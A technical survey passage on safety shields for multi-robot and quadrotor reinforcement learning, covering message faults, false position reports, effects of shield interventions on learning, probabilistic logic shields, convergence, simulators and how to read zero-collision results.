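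Slow flight also makes old information less harmful. In *LEARN*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) had eight simulated quadrotors exchange positions and velocities 5 times per second instead of 50. In a task where the drones swapped places among obstacles, 86 percent reached their goals without a collision at the higher rate and 89 percent at the lower one. With 50 trials per setting, this difference is probably noise. The drones flew at less than 1 m/s on average, so at the lower rate they moved less than about 20 cm between messages. Chiu and colleagues warn that sudden velocity changes, such as after hitting an obstacle, could raise the risk sharply at low rates.

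In *EgoSwarm* (2026), a robot-swarm policy trained partly on human demonstrations completed 72.2 percent of its tasks under normal conditions. With 30 percent of messages lost and an extra delay of 100 milliseconds, it completed 66.7 percent. The test measured task success, so it does not show how many failures were collisions.

None of these four policies is guaranteed to avoid collisions. A shield could add that guarantee while keeping the benefit of prediction. The policy would plan with the predicted position, and the shield would check each action against the whole set B.

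### False positions

A false report can leave the neighbor's true position outside B, in which case the shield's guarantee no longer applies. The cause may be a broken GPS receiver, mixed-up coordinates or deliberate deception.

If a report places a neighbor closer than it is, the shield blocks safe actions or makes the drone take evasive action. Repeated reports of this kind can keep a drone hovering until its battery runs low. If a report places the neighbor farther away than it is, the shield can approve a move that causes a collision. The same error can also prevent two dynamic shields from merging, so neither checks the drones' joint action.

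One defense is to compare each neighbor's report with readings from the drone's own sensors. *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) trains a policy that tracks neighbors by LiDAR, a laser range sensor, and needs no messages. The simulation uses position errors with a standard deviation of 2 cm, based on hardware tests. A shield could use the same sensor to check reports, but with GPS errors of up to 1.5 m, it could not distinguish a false report that is off by 1 m from ordinary GPS error.

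The check also assumes the neighbor is in view. This LiDAR covers from 7 degrees below the horizontal to 52 degrees above, so at a distance of 5 m it misses any drone more than about 0.6 m lower. Walls and other drones can also block the view. If the sensor and the report disagree, the shield can keep both positions in B. This protects the drone as long as either is right, but false reports can still cause needless maneuvers. The shield can safely discard the reported position only if the sensor would certainly have detected a drone there.

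A plausibility check tests whether the neighbor could physically have moved from its last accepted position to the new one. With exact measurements 0.1 seconds apart and a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s², the new position can differ from the predicted one by at most 2.5 cm. After a second without messages, the limit is 2.5 m, so lost messages weaken the check. The check catches sudden jumps but assumes that the first report was true. A false position that drifts from the true one at a steady 0.5 m/s can pass every check and be 10 m off after 20 seconds.

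The team can also tolerate a fixed number f of faulty robots if enough robots measure the same neighbor. For example, if three drones report that a neighbor is 9.9, 10.2 and 35 m along a corridor, the median is 10.2 m, so the false value of 35 m has little effect. With 2f + 1 measurements, of which at most f are false, the median lies between the lowest and highest correct measurements. The shield can then add a margin for normal measurement error around the median position. This defense assumes that at most f robots are faulty, that no robot can pose as several, and that at least 2f + 1 robots can see the neighbor. A GPS fault that affects the whole team at once would make more than f robots faulty.

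### Which guarantees survive

The table assumes that the shield's model of motion is correct and that its game has a winning region.

| Fault | Remaining guarantee | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Late messages | absolute | the delay never exceeds the limit used in the game |
| Up to k messages lost in a row | absolute | the shield covers the longest resulting silence |
| Random loss without a limit | probabilistic | the loss model includes long outages |
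| Random loss, with a promise to brake | absolute | all drones keep the promise and start far enough apart to stop |
| Measurement error | absolute | the true state is always within the error limit |
| False report, neighbor in view | absolute | the drone's own sensor has a known error limit and never misses the neighbor |
| False report, neighbor out of view | absolute | at most f of at least 2f + 1 other observers are faulty |
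| False report, no independent check | none | n/a |

Several of these conditions are uncertain. If GPS errors stay within 1.5 m only 99.9 percent of the time, a shield that assumes this limit has only a probabilistic guarantee, even though its game contains no probabilities. Local shields that exchange no messages are unaffected by late or lost messages, but they can still allow a collision if a sensor misses a neighbor.

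## How shield interventions change what a team learns

A learning program improves a policy using records of the state, action, reward and next state. When a post-shield intervenes, the robot carries out a different action from the one the policy chose. The program can record either action, and which one it records affects what the policy learns about unsafe actions.

### One replaced action, recorded two ways

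Q-learning shows the effect in a single line of arithmetic. It keeps a value Q(s, a) for every state and action, which estimates the return that will follow. After each step, it updates the value:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ in that state.

Suppose a drone hovers beside a building, and its learned values for moving east and moving north are both 0. The policy picks east, which leads into the building, and the shield sends the drone north instead. The move gives a reward of −1, and the best value in the next cell is 10. With a learning rate α = 0.5 and a discount factor γ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so the value that the program updates rises from 0 to 4.

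If the program records the policy's own choice, the value of east rises to 4. The drone then tries east again, the shield again sends it north, and the value climbs to 6, then 7, and eventually approaches 8. The program has credited east, which would have hit the building, with the outcome of going north. If the program records north instead, the drone will choose north next time.

| What the program records | Q(s, east) | Q(s, north) |
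|---|---|---|
| The policy's choice | 4 | 0 |
| The executed action | 0 | 4 |
| The policy's choice, with a penalty of 10 | −1 | 0 |
| Both the penalized choice and the executed action | −1 | 4 |

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends assigning the reward to the executed action. The drawback is that the blocked action, east, then keeps its initial value of 0. If the target were so far away that every safe move had a negative value, east would have the highest value, and the policy would keep proposing it.

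Recording the executed action also biases updates in on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), which assume that the recorded actions came from the current policy. Suppose the policy picks east in 90 of 100 visits and north in 10, and the shield replaces every east with north. The record then contains north 100 times, ten times as often as the policy chose it, so the update gives north too much weight. Recording the policy's choices avoids this mismatch, but east and north then have identical outcomes, so training does not teach the policy to stop choosing east.

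### Masks, penalties and double records

A mask avoids the ambiguity because the policy can choose only allowed actions. The maximum in the update formula should then cover only the allowed actions in the next state. If a blocked action in that state still had an old value of 20, including it would raise the target from 8 to 17.

For a team, masking requires lists that form a product set, which can exclude some safe joint actions.

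Post-shields avoid that restriction but need a recording method. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the four methods in the table on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover in a vertical plane despite random disturbances, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Some shields replaced an unsafe action with a random safe one, and others projected it to the closest safe one.

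Recording the policy's choice with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both projection and random replacement. It also earned more reward than the unshielded learners did on average. Recording the executed action, alone or together with the penalized choice, helped with projection but hurt with random replacement, especially for PPO. A random replacement usually differs more from the policy's choice than a projected action does, so the policy is less likely to have produced it.

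When training recorded the action the policy chose and added no penalty, replacement also did better on average than projection or masking. Projection moves every unsafe action to the edge of the safe set, so the policy tries those edge actions far more often than others. Several unsafe proposals in a row can then leave the drone with very few safe actions. The masking result is weak evidence about grid worlds, because the quadrotor's actions were continuous and the mask had to approximate the safe ones with a box.

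A constant penalty was enough in these tests, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need careful tuning for other tasks. If it is too large, a drone may learn to avoid the doorway, since the shield never intervenes when the drone stays away.

### What the other robots learn from a correction

Correcting one robot also changes what its neighbors experience. Suppose the blue and orange robots try to swap places in the corridor, and the shield turns orange around. Blue carries out the action it chose, so its own record looks accurate, but the good outcome depended on the shield. As a result, blue learns to expect orange to get out of the way.

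In some algorithms, such as MADDPG, each robot trains a model of the other robots' policies from their observed actions. Under a post-shield, the observed actions are the corrected ones, so blue's model predicts how orange acts when shielded.

Which robot the shield corrects can determine which one learns to yield. Suppose two robots, orange and blue, each get 8 points for getting through and 2 for giving way, and each correction subtracts a penalty p from the corrected robot's score. If the shield always corrects orange, then orange gets only 2 − p when it pushes forward, because the shield makes it give way. Yielding is therefore better for orange whenever p is above 0. Blue gets 8 points each time, so it has no reason to change.

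Now suppose the shield corrects one of the two at random. If both push, each can expect

½ × 8 + ½ × (2 − p) = 5 − p/2

With p = 1, this is 4.5 points, more than the 2 points for yielding. Both robots therefore keep pushing, and the shield intervenes every time. Yielding to a robot that pushes is better only when p is above 6. A random rule treats the robots equally, but it needs a much larger penalty to teach either of them to yield.

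ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalize only the robots whose actions the shield changes. If the team shared one reward, every robot would receive the same penalty and could not tell whose action caused it. Suppose the shield independently corrects each of six drones in 20 percent of steps, and each correction costs the whole team 1 point. A drone's own choice changes the total by at most 1 point, while corrections to the other five make the total vary with a standard deviation of about 0.9. With 20 drones, the standard deviation rises to about 1.7. A drone in a larger team therefore needs more samples to learn which of its own actions are unsafe.

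### Reward on the four grid maps

In the experiments by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, the effect of shields on reward varied widely between maps. The robots earned 100 points for reaching the target and lost 1 point per move, 10 for hitting a wall and 30 for hitting each other. The table gives average rewards after 1,000 training episodes with CQ-learning.

| Map | No shield | Centralized shield | Factored shields |
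|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 89.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Pentagon | 89.0 | 88.4 | 84.9 |
| MIT | 30.4 | 73.9 | 38.0 |
| SUNY | 84.8 | 88.4 | 83.8 |

The centralized shield's half-point loss on Pentagon could be due to chance. Its largest gain was on MIT, where the robots needed 28 steps instead of 43. The shortest possible route took 18 steps, so the shielded robots had still not found the best policy.

The low reward for factored shields on MIT is harder to explain. Robots with factored shields needed only 1.6 more steps than robots with the centralized shield, and neither team had any collisions, yet the factored team's reward was 36 points lower. With a penalty of 1 point per move, waiting at borders cannot account for the gap. Other possible causes are collisions with walls, penalties from the shields, or robots that failed to reach their targets, but the study includes no explanation.

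Factored shields lowered the reward in the antipodal task with four particles. The unshielded team in that task had about 0.7 collisions per episode, and each collision reduced the reward by only 1 point. If avoiding a collision delayed the particles enough to lose more than 1 point, colliding earned a higher reward. In "cross", the other four-particle task, the shielded and unshielded teams earned similar rewards.

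### Why restriction can help or hurt

A shield can speed up learning by keeping a robot out of places where it has nothing useful to learn. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, describe an environment with three regions, where the first is a harmless dead end, the second always leads to the target, and the third carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that initially chooses at random enters the second region in only a third of its episodes, and if rewards are rare, the other two can look attractive for a long time. A shield that blocks both dead ends and disasters sends every episode through the second region, but one that only prevents disasters would still let the agent waste time in the dead end.

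Episodes also last longer when they do not end in a crash. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this with a two-player version of Snake, in which a learning snake competes with a trained opponent for apples. A simple Q-learner trained with a shield won 96 of 100 test games, compared with 54 for one trained without a shield.

Too much restriction has the opposite effect. In the same study, a neural-network learner earned slightly more reward during training when its shield allowed actions with up to a 50 percent risk of collision than when the limit was 1 percent. Under the stricter limit, the snake often could not reach an apple in time, and its opponent won by eating faster. A collision in Snake only loses the game, so this result does not justify accepting such risks with drones.

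*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that exploring unsafe states can also help an agent generalize and understand its task. For example, a drone that has never overshot a fence in simulation has no experience of returning from outside it.

### Training with the shield or adding it later

If a robot will always fly with a shield, the engineer can train the policy with the shield or add the shield after training. Yang and Yoshida compared these approaches for two robots on a 3 × 3 grid. Each robot could see one cell in every direction, and the number of obstacles varied. All policies came from tabular Q-learning.

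With the permissive shield, both approaches did about equally well and reached more targets than any other policy in the comparison. With the conservative shield, both did only slightly better than robots that chose at random from the shield's lists. In this test, performance depended more on how much the shield allowed than on when the researchers added it. A policy trained with a collision penalty and no shield still had some collisions, and it reached slightly fewer targets than a policy trained only to reach targets.

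The comparison covers one tiny environment and reports only learning curves, so it cannot rule out a moderate difference. A shield that blocks few useful moves also leaves little for a policy to adapt to. But in the cruise-control test by Brorholt and colleagues, training with the shield worked much better than adding it after training. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most post-shields intervene only when the policy is about to take an unsafe action, and the safe action they force may be a poor one. A drone trained without the shield may fly up to a blocked shortcut and have to turn back, whereas one trained with it can learn to take the longer route from the start.

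### Policies that depend on their shield

A policy trained under a shield may perform badly without it. The Snake study measured this with a learner rewarded for cutting off its opponent, which requires risky moves. In two of the training runs, the learner lost 100 points for every action the shield blocked. After training, each policy played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a shield with a 1 percent risk limit.

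| Training | Games won without a shield | Games won with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% risk limit | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% limit | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four policies performed about equally well, which agrees with Yang and Yoshida's result. Without it, the policy trained under the plain shield won 208 fewer games, while the one trained without a shield won only 43 fewer. The penalties reduced this dependence on the shield but did not remove it. One explanation in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* is that the shield blocks an action several steps before the possible crash, so the learner never experiences the crash and may have more difficulty learning what the penalty is for.

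If engineers intend to remove the shield eventually, they can phase it out during training. Carr and colleagues report that agents can learn to imitate a shield as it is slowly disabled, and that they remain safe afterward. The researchers suggest this for shields that are too cautious, where entering a forbidden state would be unfortunate but not critical. The resulting policy has no safety guarantee, so the method is unsuitable for preventing midair collisions.

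Both studies trained a single learner. In a team, robots can also come to depend on one another's shields. Suppose drone 1's shield has always made it wait at the doorway while drone 2 flies through. Drone 2 may learn to enter without slowing down. If drone 1's shield then fails, drone 1 may fly into the doorway, a situation that drone 2 never encountered in training. Running some training episodes in simulation with one shield switched off could expose the problem before a real flight.

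### Probabilistic logic shields for teams

Probabilistic logic shields make unsafe actions less likely instead of blocking them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) introduced them for single agents, and Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended them to teams. The designer writes the rule as a logic program that estimates the probability P(safe | s, a) that an action is safe. The shield then changes the policy π to

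π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

where P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy in state s. Because the formula is differentiable, the program can also train the policy directly to become safer.

Suppose each drone at the doorway flies with probability 0.8 and waits with probability 0.2. Flying is safe with an estimated probability of 0.5, and waiting is always safe. The average safety is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the shielded probability of flying is 0.8 × 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.67. If both drones use this shield and choose independently, the probability of a collision falls from 0.64 to 0.44.

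This example is consistent with Chatterji and Acar's proof that the shielded policies are at least as safe as the originals in expectation, as measured by each robot's own logic program. Individual steps can still be unsafe, and the estimate can be wrong about the other robots. Here it is based on the other drone waiting half the time, but that drone now waits only a third of the time.

Their experiments use games in which "safe" means following a norm such as cooperation. In Stag-Hunt, two players earn a large reward if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts the stag alone is penalized. Hunting a hare earns a small, reliable reward. Unshielded PPO learners nearly always hunted hares and earned 2 points per step. Shielded learners earned 5, but their shield forbade hunting hares, so they had nothing to learn.

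In another game, Centipede, two players take turns deciding whether to continue, which increases the final payout, or to stop and take slightly more than half. Unshielded PPO learners averaged 43 points per episode of up to 50 steps, while learners whose shield discouraged early stopping always earned 100.5. Random exploration rarely reaches the later stages, so unshielded learners see little evidence that continuing increases the payout. By the paper's estimate, the chance of reaching stage ℓ is about 0.25 to the power ℓ − 1, or 0.4 percent for stage 5.

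Two agents have more to learn in a grid version of Stag-Hunt, where plants replace hares, because they have to move toward the stag before they can hunt it. The weak shield encourages cooperation only when both agents are near a stag, while the strong shield encourages it everywhere. The figures are per-episode averages over five random seeds.

| Shield | Plants harvested | Stags caught | Penalties for hunting alone | Reward in tests |
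|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7 | 0.1 | 5.5 | 16 |
| Weak | 18.7 | 12.8 | 14.3 | 80 |
| Strong | 11.3 | 77.3 | 11.1 | 393 |

The strong shield increased the reward about 24-fold, mostly because its rule contained information about where to find the reward. A collision rule does not contain this information. Both shields also at least doubled the number of failed solo hunts, since the agents took more risks to cooperate.

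The same study tested teams in which only some agents had shields. In one game, each of five agents decides whether to put a coin into a pot, which is then multiplied and divided equally among them. Shielded agents always contributed. Teams with more shielded agents cooperated more, and the effect was strongest when all agents shared one neural network. In that setup, training the shielded agents also changed the network that the unshielded agents used.

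Sharing a network among agents can save effort if a fleet of identical drones should all learn the same habits, but it can also spread a rule to robots it does not suit. In a public goods game where the pot was multiplied by only 0.5 on average, an agent got back a tenth of each coin it contributed. Unshielded agents that shared a network still contributed more than those with separate networks, although this lowered their own rewards.

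### Convergence and optimality

For a single learner, a fixed shield does not prevent convergence. Let σ(s, a) be the action that the robot executes when the policy chooses a. The shield and the environment together then form a new MDP:

P′(s, a) = P(s, σ(s, a))

R′(s, a) = R(s, σ(s, a))

An algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one. In the building example, east and north have the same effect in the new MDP, so giving both a value of 8 is correct as long as the shield stays on. Krasowski and colleagues cite an analysis by Gros, Zanon and Bemporad that also concludes that Q-learning needs no change if it records the action the policy chose. Policy-gradient methods, which adjust action probabilities directly, must account for the shield's projection in the gradient.

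The learned policy is optimal only among the policies the shield allows. For example, if drone 2 carries the more urgent package but the local lists at the doorway always give drone 1 the right of way, drone 2 will never go first, however long the team trains.

The argument also requires the state to include everything the shield uses. Under the low-battery rule, the shield may block a move that it allowed in the same place a minute earlier. If the policy observes only its position, the same observation and action can lead to different results. Adding the state of the rule's automaton to the policy's input solves this.

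With several learners, the new MDP changes during training because each robot's environment includes the other robots, whose policies keep changing. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out that this invalidates the usual convergence proofs even without a shield. A centralized shield adds a second source of change, because whether it corrects orange depends on what blue chose. As blue's policy changes, the same choice by orange leads to different corrections. Local lists, which depend only on the state or on what the robot has observed, avoid this second source. Cascading learning avoids the first by training one robot at a time.

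Shields that change during training also violate the assumption. Examples include risk limits that adapt to the agent's performance, shields recomputed from new data, and contracts that a bandit algorithm switches between episodes. Learning may still converge if the changes become rare, but the argument for convergence under a fixed shield no longer applies.

Chatterji and Acar prove that their version of Q-learning converges to an optimal safe policy if it has perfect safety information in every state and either stores its values in a table or computes them with a linear function. The proof does not cover neural networks. Off-policy algorithms must also explore every state and action that the learned policy may use.

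Even when several learners converge, they may settle on a poor equilibrium, as the unshielded hare hunters did. In an equilibrium, no robot can do better by changing only its own policy. A shield can remove a poor equilibrium by blocking the actions that sustain it, but it can also create one. For example, if two drones both prefer to wait at the doorway because the shield penalizes whichever one it corrects, neither may ever learn to go first.

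## Simulation benchmarks for drones and multi-robot teams

Researchers have tested most shields for teams of learning robots only in simulation. Some simulators move robots from cell to cell on a grid, while others compute the forces on every rotor. The review *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) notes that work on safe reinforcement learning often uses physics engines, but that grid worlds are also common. A simulator can reveal a flaw in a shield only if it reproduces the effect that causes the flaw.

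### Grid worlds and path finding

In a grid world, the safety game can contain exactly the same states and moves as the simulator, so a proof about the game covers everything that can happen in the test. Such tests can measure how fast the computation grows and how much a shield slows the team down, but not how well the model fits a real drone.

Rewards from different grid worlds are hard to compare. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues put two robots on each map and subtracted 30 points when the robots hit each other. Xiao and colleagues used four robots per map and subtracted 10 points for a collision. A robot that reached its target also stayed there until the others had finished, which meant it could block them.

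Studies also differ in what they count as a collision. Some grid tests do not count it as a collision when two robots swap places. Several of the simulators that Adalat and colleagues used prevent robots from sharing a cell. Pressure Plate moves the robots one at a time in random order and cancels any move into an occupied cell. In Connector, if two robots choose the same cell, the simulator cancels the lower-numbered robot's move. A shield against collisions would be redundant in these tasks. The study instead uses coordination rules, such as keeping another robot's reserved route clear.

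### Particles with momentum

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment is a set of simple tasks for disc-shaped robots on an unbounded plane. In the version that Xiao's group used, a robot's state consists of two position values and two velocity values. This model is detailed enough to reveal when a shield looks ahead for less time than a robot needs to brake.

A particle can accelerate in any direction at once, but a quadrotor has to tilt first. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021), in *safe-control-gym*, give the equation for this rotation when the drone moves in a vertical plane:

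angular acceleration = (T₂ − T₁) d / I

Here T₁ and T₂ are the thrusts of the two rotor pairs, d is the lever arm and I is the moment of inertia. To move sideways, the controller makes the thrusts unequal, which starts a rotation. The rotation gradually changes the tilt, and the sideways acceleration changes only as the tilt does.

Suppose a drone flies at 5 m/s with a forward tilt of 20 degrees and needs 0.3 seconds to rotate to a backward tilt of 20 degrees. Its speed hardly changes during the rotation, so it covers about 1.5 m before it starts to slow down noticeably. A shield computed for particles would not account for this distance.

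### Quadrotor simulators

Two simulators come from the same laboratory at the University of Toronto. *Learning to Fly* (Panerati, Zheng et al., 2021) presents gym-pybullet-drones, which simulates teams of quadrotors. Safe-control-gym simulates a single robot but has built-in safety limits. The table describes both as of their 2021 papers.

| Feature | gym-pybullet-drones | safe-control-gym |
|---|---|---|
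| Motion | full three-dimensional flight | vertical flight (2 state values) or flight in a vertical plane (6 values) |
| Actions | rotor speeds, thrust and torques, or a target velocity | total thrust, or the thrusts of two rotor pairs |
| Drones | up to 80 in the speed tests, across four simulations | 1 |
| Safety limits | left to the user | limits on states and inputs, checked at every step |
| Disturbances | drag, ground effect and downwash | noise, steps and impulses in commands or measurements; outside forces such as wind; random mass and inertia |
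| Speed compared with real time | 17 times for one drone, 2.3 times for ten | 10 to 20 times |
| Rules with memory | need an added monitor | need an added monitor |
| Late or lost messages | need an added message simulator | not applicable to one drone |

In safe-control-gym, a safety limit has the form c(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u is the input. For example, the rule that a drone's position p must stay outside a circle of radius r centered at z becomes r² − |p − z|² ≤ 0.

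The simulator also gives the controller symbolic equations of motion, from which a program could compute a shield. These equations may differ from those of the simulated robot. In some tests, Yuan and colleagues gave controllers a model with parameters overestimated by 150 percent. A similar test could show how well a shield works when its model is wrong. The paper on gym-pybullet-drones lists symbolic equations as a planned extension.

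The main advantage of gym-pybullet-drones for team tests is its model of rotor wash, also called downwash. The downward force on the lower drone is

W = k₁ (r / (4δ_z))² exp( −½ ( δ_xy / (k₂δ_z + k₃) )² )

where r is the propeller radius, δ_z and δ_xy are the vertical and horizontal distances between the drones, and k₁ to k₃ are constants from experiments. Directly below the upper drone, doubling the vertical distance cuts the force to a quarter.

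Panerati and colleagues compared the downwash model with logs from two Crazyflies that crossed at heights of 0.5 and 1 m. The simulated positions matched closely, but the model did not fully reproduce how the lower drone pitched or how this changed its horizontal speed. One reason is that the model applies the whole force at the drone's center of mass, so the force can't tilt the drone. Researchers could use this model to test whether a separation rule leaves enough vertical space, but it could underestimate how far downwash pushes a drone sideways.

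### Newer and faster simulators

Several newer simulators aim to produce training data faster. *OmniDrones* runs many simulations in parallel on graphics processors. It focuses on low-level control and leaves for future work the higher-level tasks where a waypoint shield would fit more naturally. *Aerial Gym Simulator* (Kulkarni, Rehberg and Alexis, 2025) also uses graphics processors. It includes conventional flight controllers and simulated depth cameras, and policies trained in it have flown on real drones.

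*MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026) provides seven task environments for one or more drones, including formation flight, gate racing and a general template for teams. Formation flight could be used to test separation rules.

*GzDRL* (2026) connects reinforcement learning to Gazebo, the physics simulator used in several of the shield demonstrations. The next table gives its speed on a workstation that ran 32 simulations in parallel. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the number of drones.

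| Drones per simulation | Steps per second | Drone updates per second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35,500 | 71,000 |
| 5 | 17,800 | 89,000 |
| 10 | 8,100 | 81,000 |
| 20 | 3,200 | 64,000 |

The computation needed for a simulation step grows roughly in proportion to the number of drones, whereas a centralized safety game grows exponentially. With two drones, GzDRL was 2.6 times as fast as gym-pybullet-drones. With twenty, Aerial Gym was faster, at 5,500 steps per second. On a laptop, Aerial Gym was faster with five or more drones.

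### Adding temporal rules and message faults

A user can add a rule with memory to any of these simulators by writing a monitor, which runs the rule's automaton alongside the simulation and records a violation when the automaton reaches its error state. For the low-battery rule, the user would also have to simulate the battery signal.

The monitor can also run on recorded flights. Bernini and colleagues scored trained controllers offline on a simulated Crazyflie, using signal temporal logic to measure how close each flight came to breaking the rule. The simulation included wind gusts and a fault that limited one motor to between 80 and 100 percent of its normal maximum command.

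The simulator gym-pybullet-drones provides the states of all drones at every step and, optionally, a table of which drones are within a set distance of one another. Simulating message faults requires an added program between the simulator and the shields. This program can delay each message by a few steps, drop some messages, and use the table to limit radio range. The shields must receive only the delivered messages. If a shield still reads exact positions from the simulator, the test does not show how it handles late information.

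Noise in position measurements needs similar care because random noise that changes at every step largely averages out, while a GPS error can last for minutes. The step disturbance in safe-control-gym is closer to a GPS error because it adds a constant offset.

### Comparing safety methods on quadrotors

Yuan's group compared four ways to handle safety limits:

- ordinary PPO, with no protection
- PPO with a "safety layer", which learns in advance how actions affect the limits and corrects unsafe actions as little as possible
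- a control barrier function that learns to correct errors in its model
- GP-MPC, a planner that improves its motion model from data and keeps a larger margin where the model is uncertain

The share of time spent violating the limits was measured only for a cart that balances a pole. After training, the three protected methods obeyed the limits about equally well. Ordinary PPO also improved but still broke the limits more often than the planner and the barrier function. These two needed far less training data than PPO with a safety layer, but they started with an approximate model of the cart.

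In the quadrotor test, the drone had to follow a path that extended beyond the permitted area, so no controller could follow the whole path and obey the limits. GP-MPC stayed within the limits. PPO with a safety layer reduced violations but had difficulty balancing path following against the limits. The paper shows the flight paths but not violation counts or returns, so the size of the difference is unclear.

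The planar quadrotor test by Kochdumper and colleagues compared a shield against a crash penalty and against no protection, but it too used a single drone. Adalat's group tested 15 variants, including constrained learners, which treat safety as a limit during optimization, but none of their six tasks involves a quadrotor. None of these studies compares shields, constrained learning and unprotected learning on a team of quadrotors.

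### How to read zero collisions

Without a proof, zero collisions in a test supports only an upper bound on the collision rate. Suppose each episode has the same unknown collision probability p and the episodes are independent. The chance of n episodes without a collision is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Episodes without a collision | 95% upper bound | Collisions in 10,000 flights at that rate |
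|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 1.5 |

Each result of zero collisions in Xiao's particle experiments comes from ten test runs. If each run is one episode, such a result is consistent with a collision rate of up to 26 percent. The shielded teams had no collisions in any of 12 settings, which cover two learning algorithms, two tasks and three team sizes. Pooling their 120 runs lowers the upper bound on the average collision rate to 2.5 percent.

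Four particles using ElSayed-Aly's factored shields had no collisions in 20,000 training episodes, which gives a 95 percent upper confidence bound of about 0.015 percent on the collision rate per episode. Because the policies changed during training, this bound applies to the average rate over training, not to the rate of the final policies.

The bound also applies only to the conditions in the test. If the drones come close to each other in only 5 percent of 20,000 episodes, only 1,000 episodes test the shield. The bound is then 0.3 percent per encounter, and a busier airspace would have more encounters per flight. An unshielded team should fly the same episodes to check how difficult the episodes are. On one of ElSayed-Aly's four maps, independent learners had no collisions even without a shield, so zero collisions with a shield on that map is weak evidence that the shield works.

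Faster simulators make stronger bounds practical. At GzDRL's speed with ten drones, 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 41 minutes. Bounding the rate at one in a million would take 3 million episodes, or a little over four days. But a shield that needs 0.05 seconds per step, like the second MERL planner with six drones, would add about 12 days to the 20,000 episodes if it ran on one computer without parallel processing.

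When a proof rules out collisions within the shield's model, a collision in simulation would mean that the software has a bug or that the simulated robots did something the model excludes. Simulation is a useful check for such problems, since Melcer and colleagues found serious bugs in several versions of their environment models. But when the shield and the simulator use the same equations, as in Xiao's main tests, the simulation can't reveal an error in those equations.

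A stronger test computes the shield from a simple model and then runs it in a more detailed simulator that includes drag and downwash. The test can also count how often a drone ends a step in a cell that the model did not list as a possible successor. Most of these errors would not cause a collision, so the count can reveal a gap in the model long before a collision does.

### What to measure

Zero collisions alone can't show that a shield is useful, because a shield that keeps every drone on the ground also has none. A fair comparison needs several other figures:

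- **Interventions per step** show how often the shield changes the policy's choices.
- **Lost return** compares the team with one that has the same task but a less restrictive shield, or none.
- **Synthesis time and memory** show whether engineers can compute the shield and fit it on a drone.
- **Online latency** should include the slowest step as well as the average, since one late answer can cause a crash.
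- **Team size at failure** is the number of robots at which the computation runs out of time or memory.

How often a shield intervenes does not always match how much return is lost. Xiao's group infer from the higher rewards of dynamic shields that these shields intervene less than barrier functions, but they report no intervention counts. Adalat's group define permissiveness as the share of a robot's available actions that its list allows, but they select contracts by return because a long list may contain many poor actions and still exclude the one the team needs.

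The next table shows what the main multi-robot studies measured.

| Study | How the robots move | Largest team | Figures reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | between cells or grid points | 4 | collisions, reward, steps, synthesis time |
| Xiao and colleagues | between cells, or as particles with momentum | 12 | collisions, reward, steps |
| Melcer and colleagues, first study | between cells, or as particles with momentum | 2 | violations, reward, joint actions allowed, synthesis time |
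| Brorholt and colleagues, contracts | as cars in a line | 10 | cost, synthesis time |
| Adalat and colleagues | between cells, on rails or as cars in a line | 3 | reward, number of certified contracts, training time |
| Yang and Yoshida | between cells | 3 | collisions, targets reached, shield failures |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues, minimum-cost shields | between cells or along precomputed trajectories | 3 | game states, synthesis time |

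Two of these studies also report the team size at which centralized shields failed, which was three robots for ElSayed-Aly's group and three cars with the full range of gaps for Brorholt's. Xiao's shields still worked with the largest team tested, so its size of 12 is not a failure point.

Only the warehouse study by Bharadwaj's group used simulated drones, and it gave no collision counts. The other studies leave out tilt, downwash, and the rotor limits shared by climbing and braking, so their results can show how a team shares space and how computation grows, but not how much extra distance a quadrotor needs to stop.
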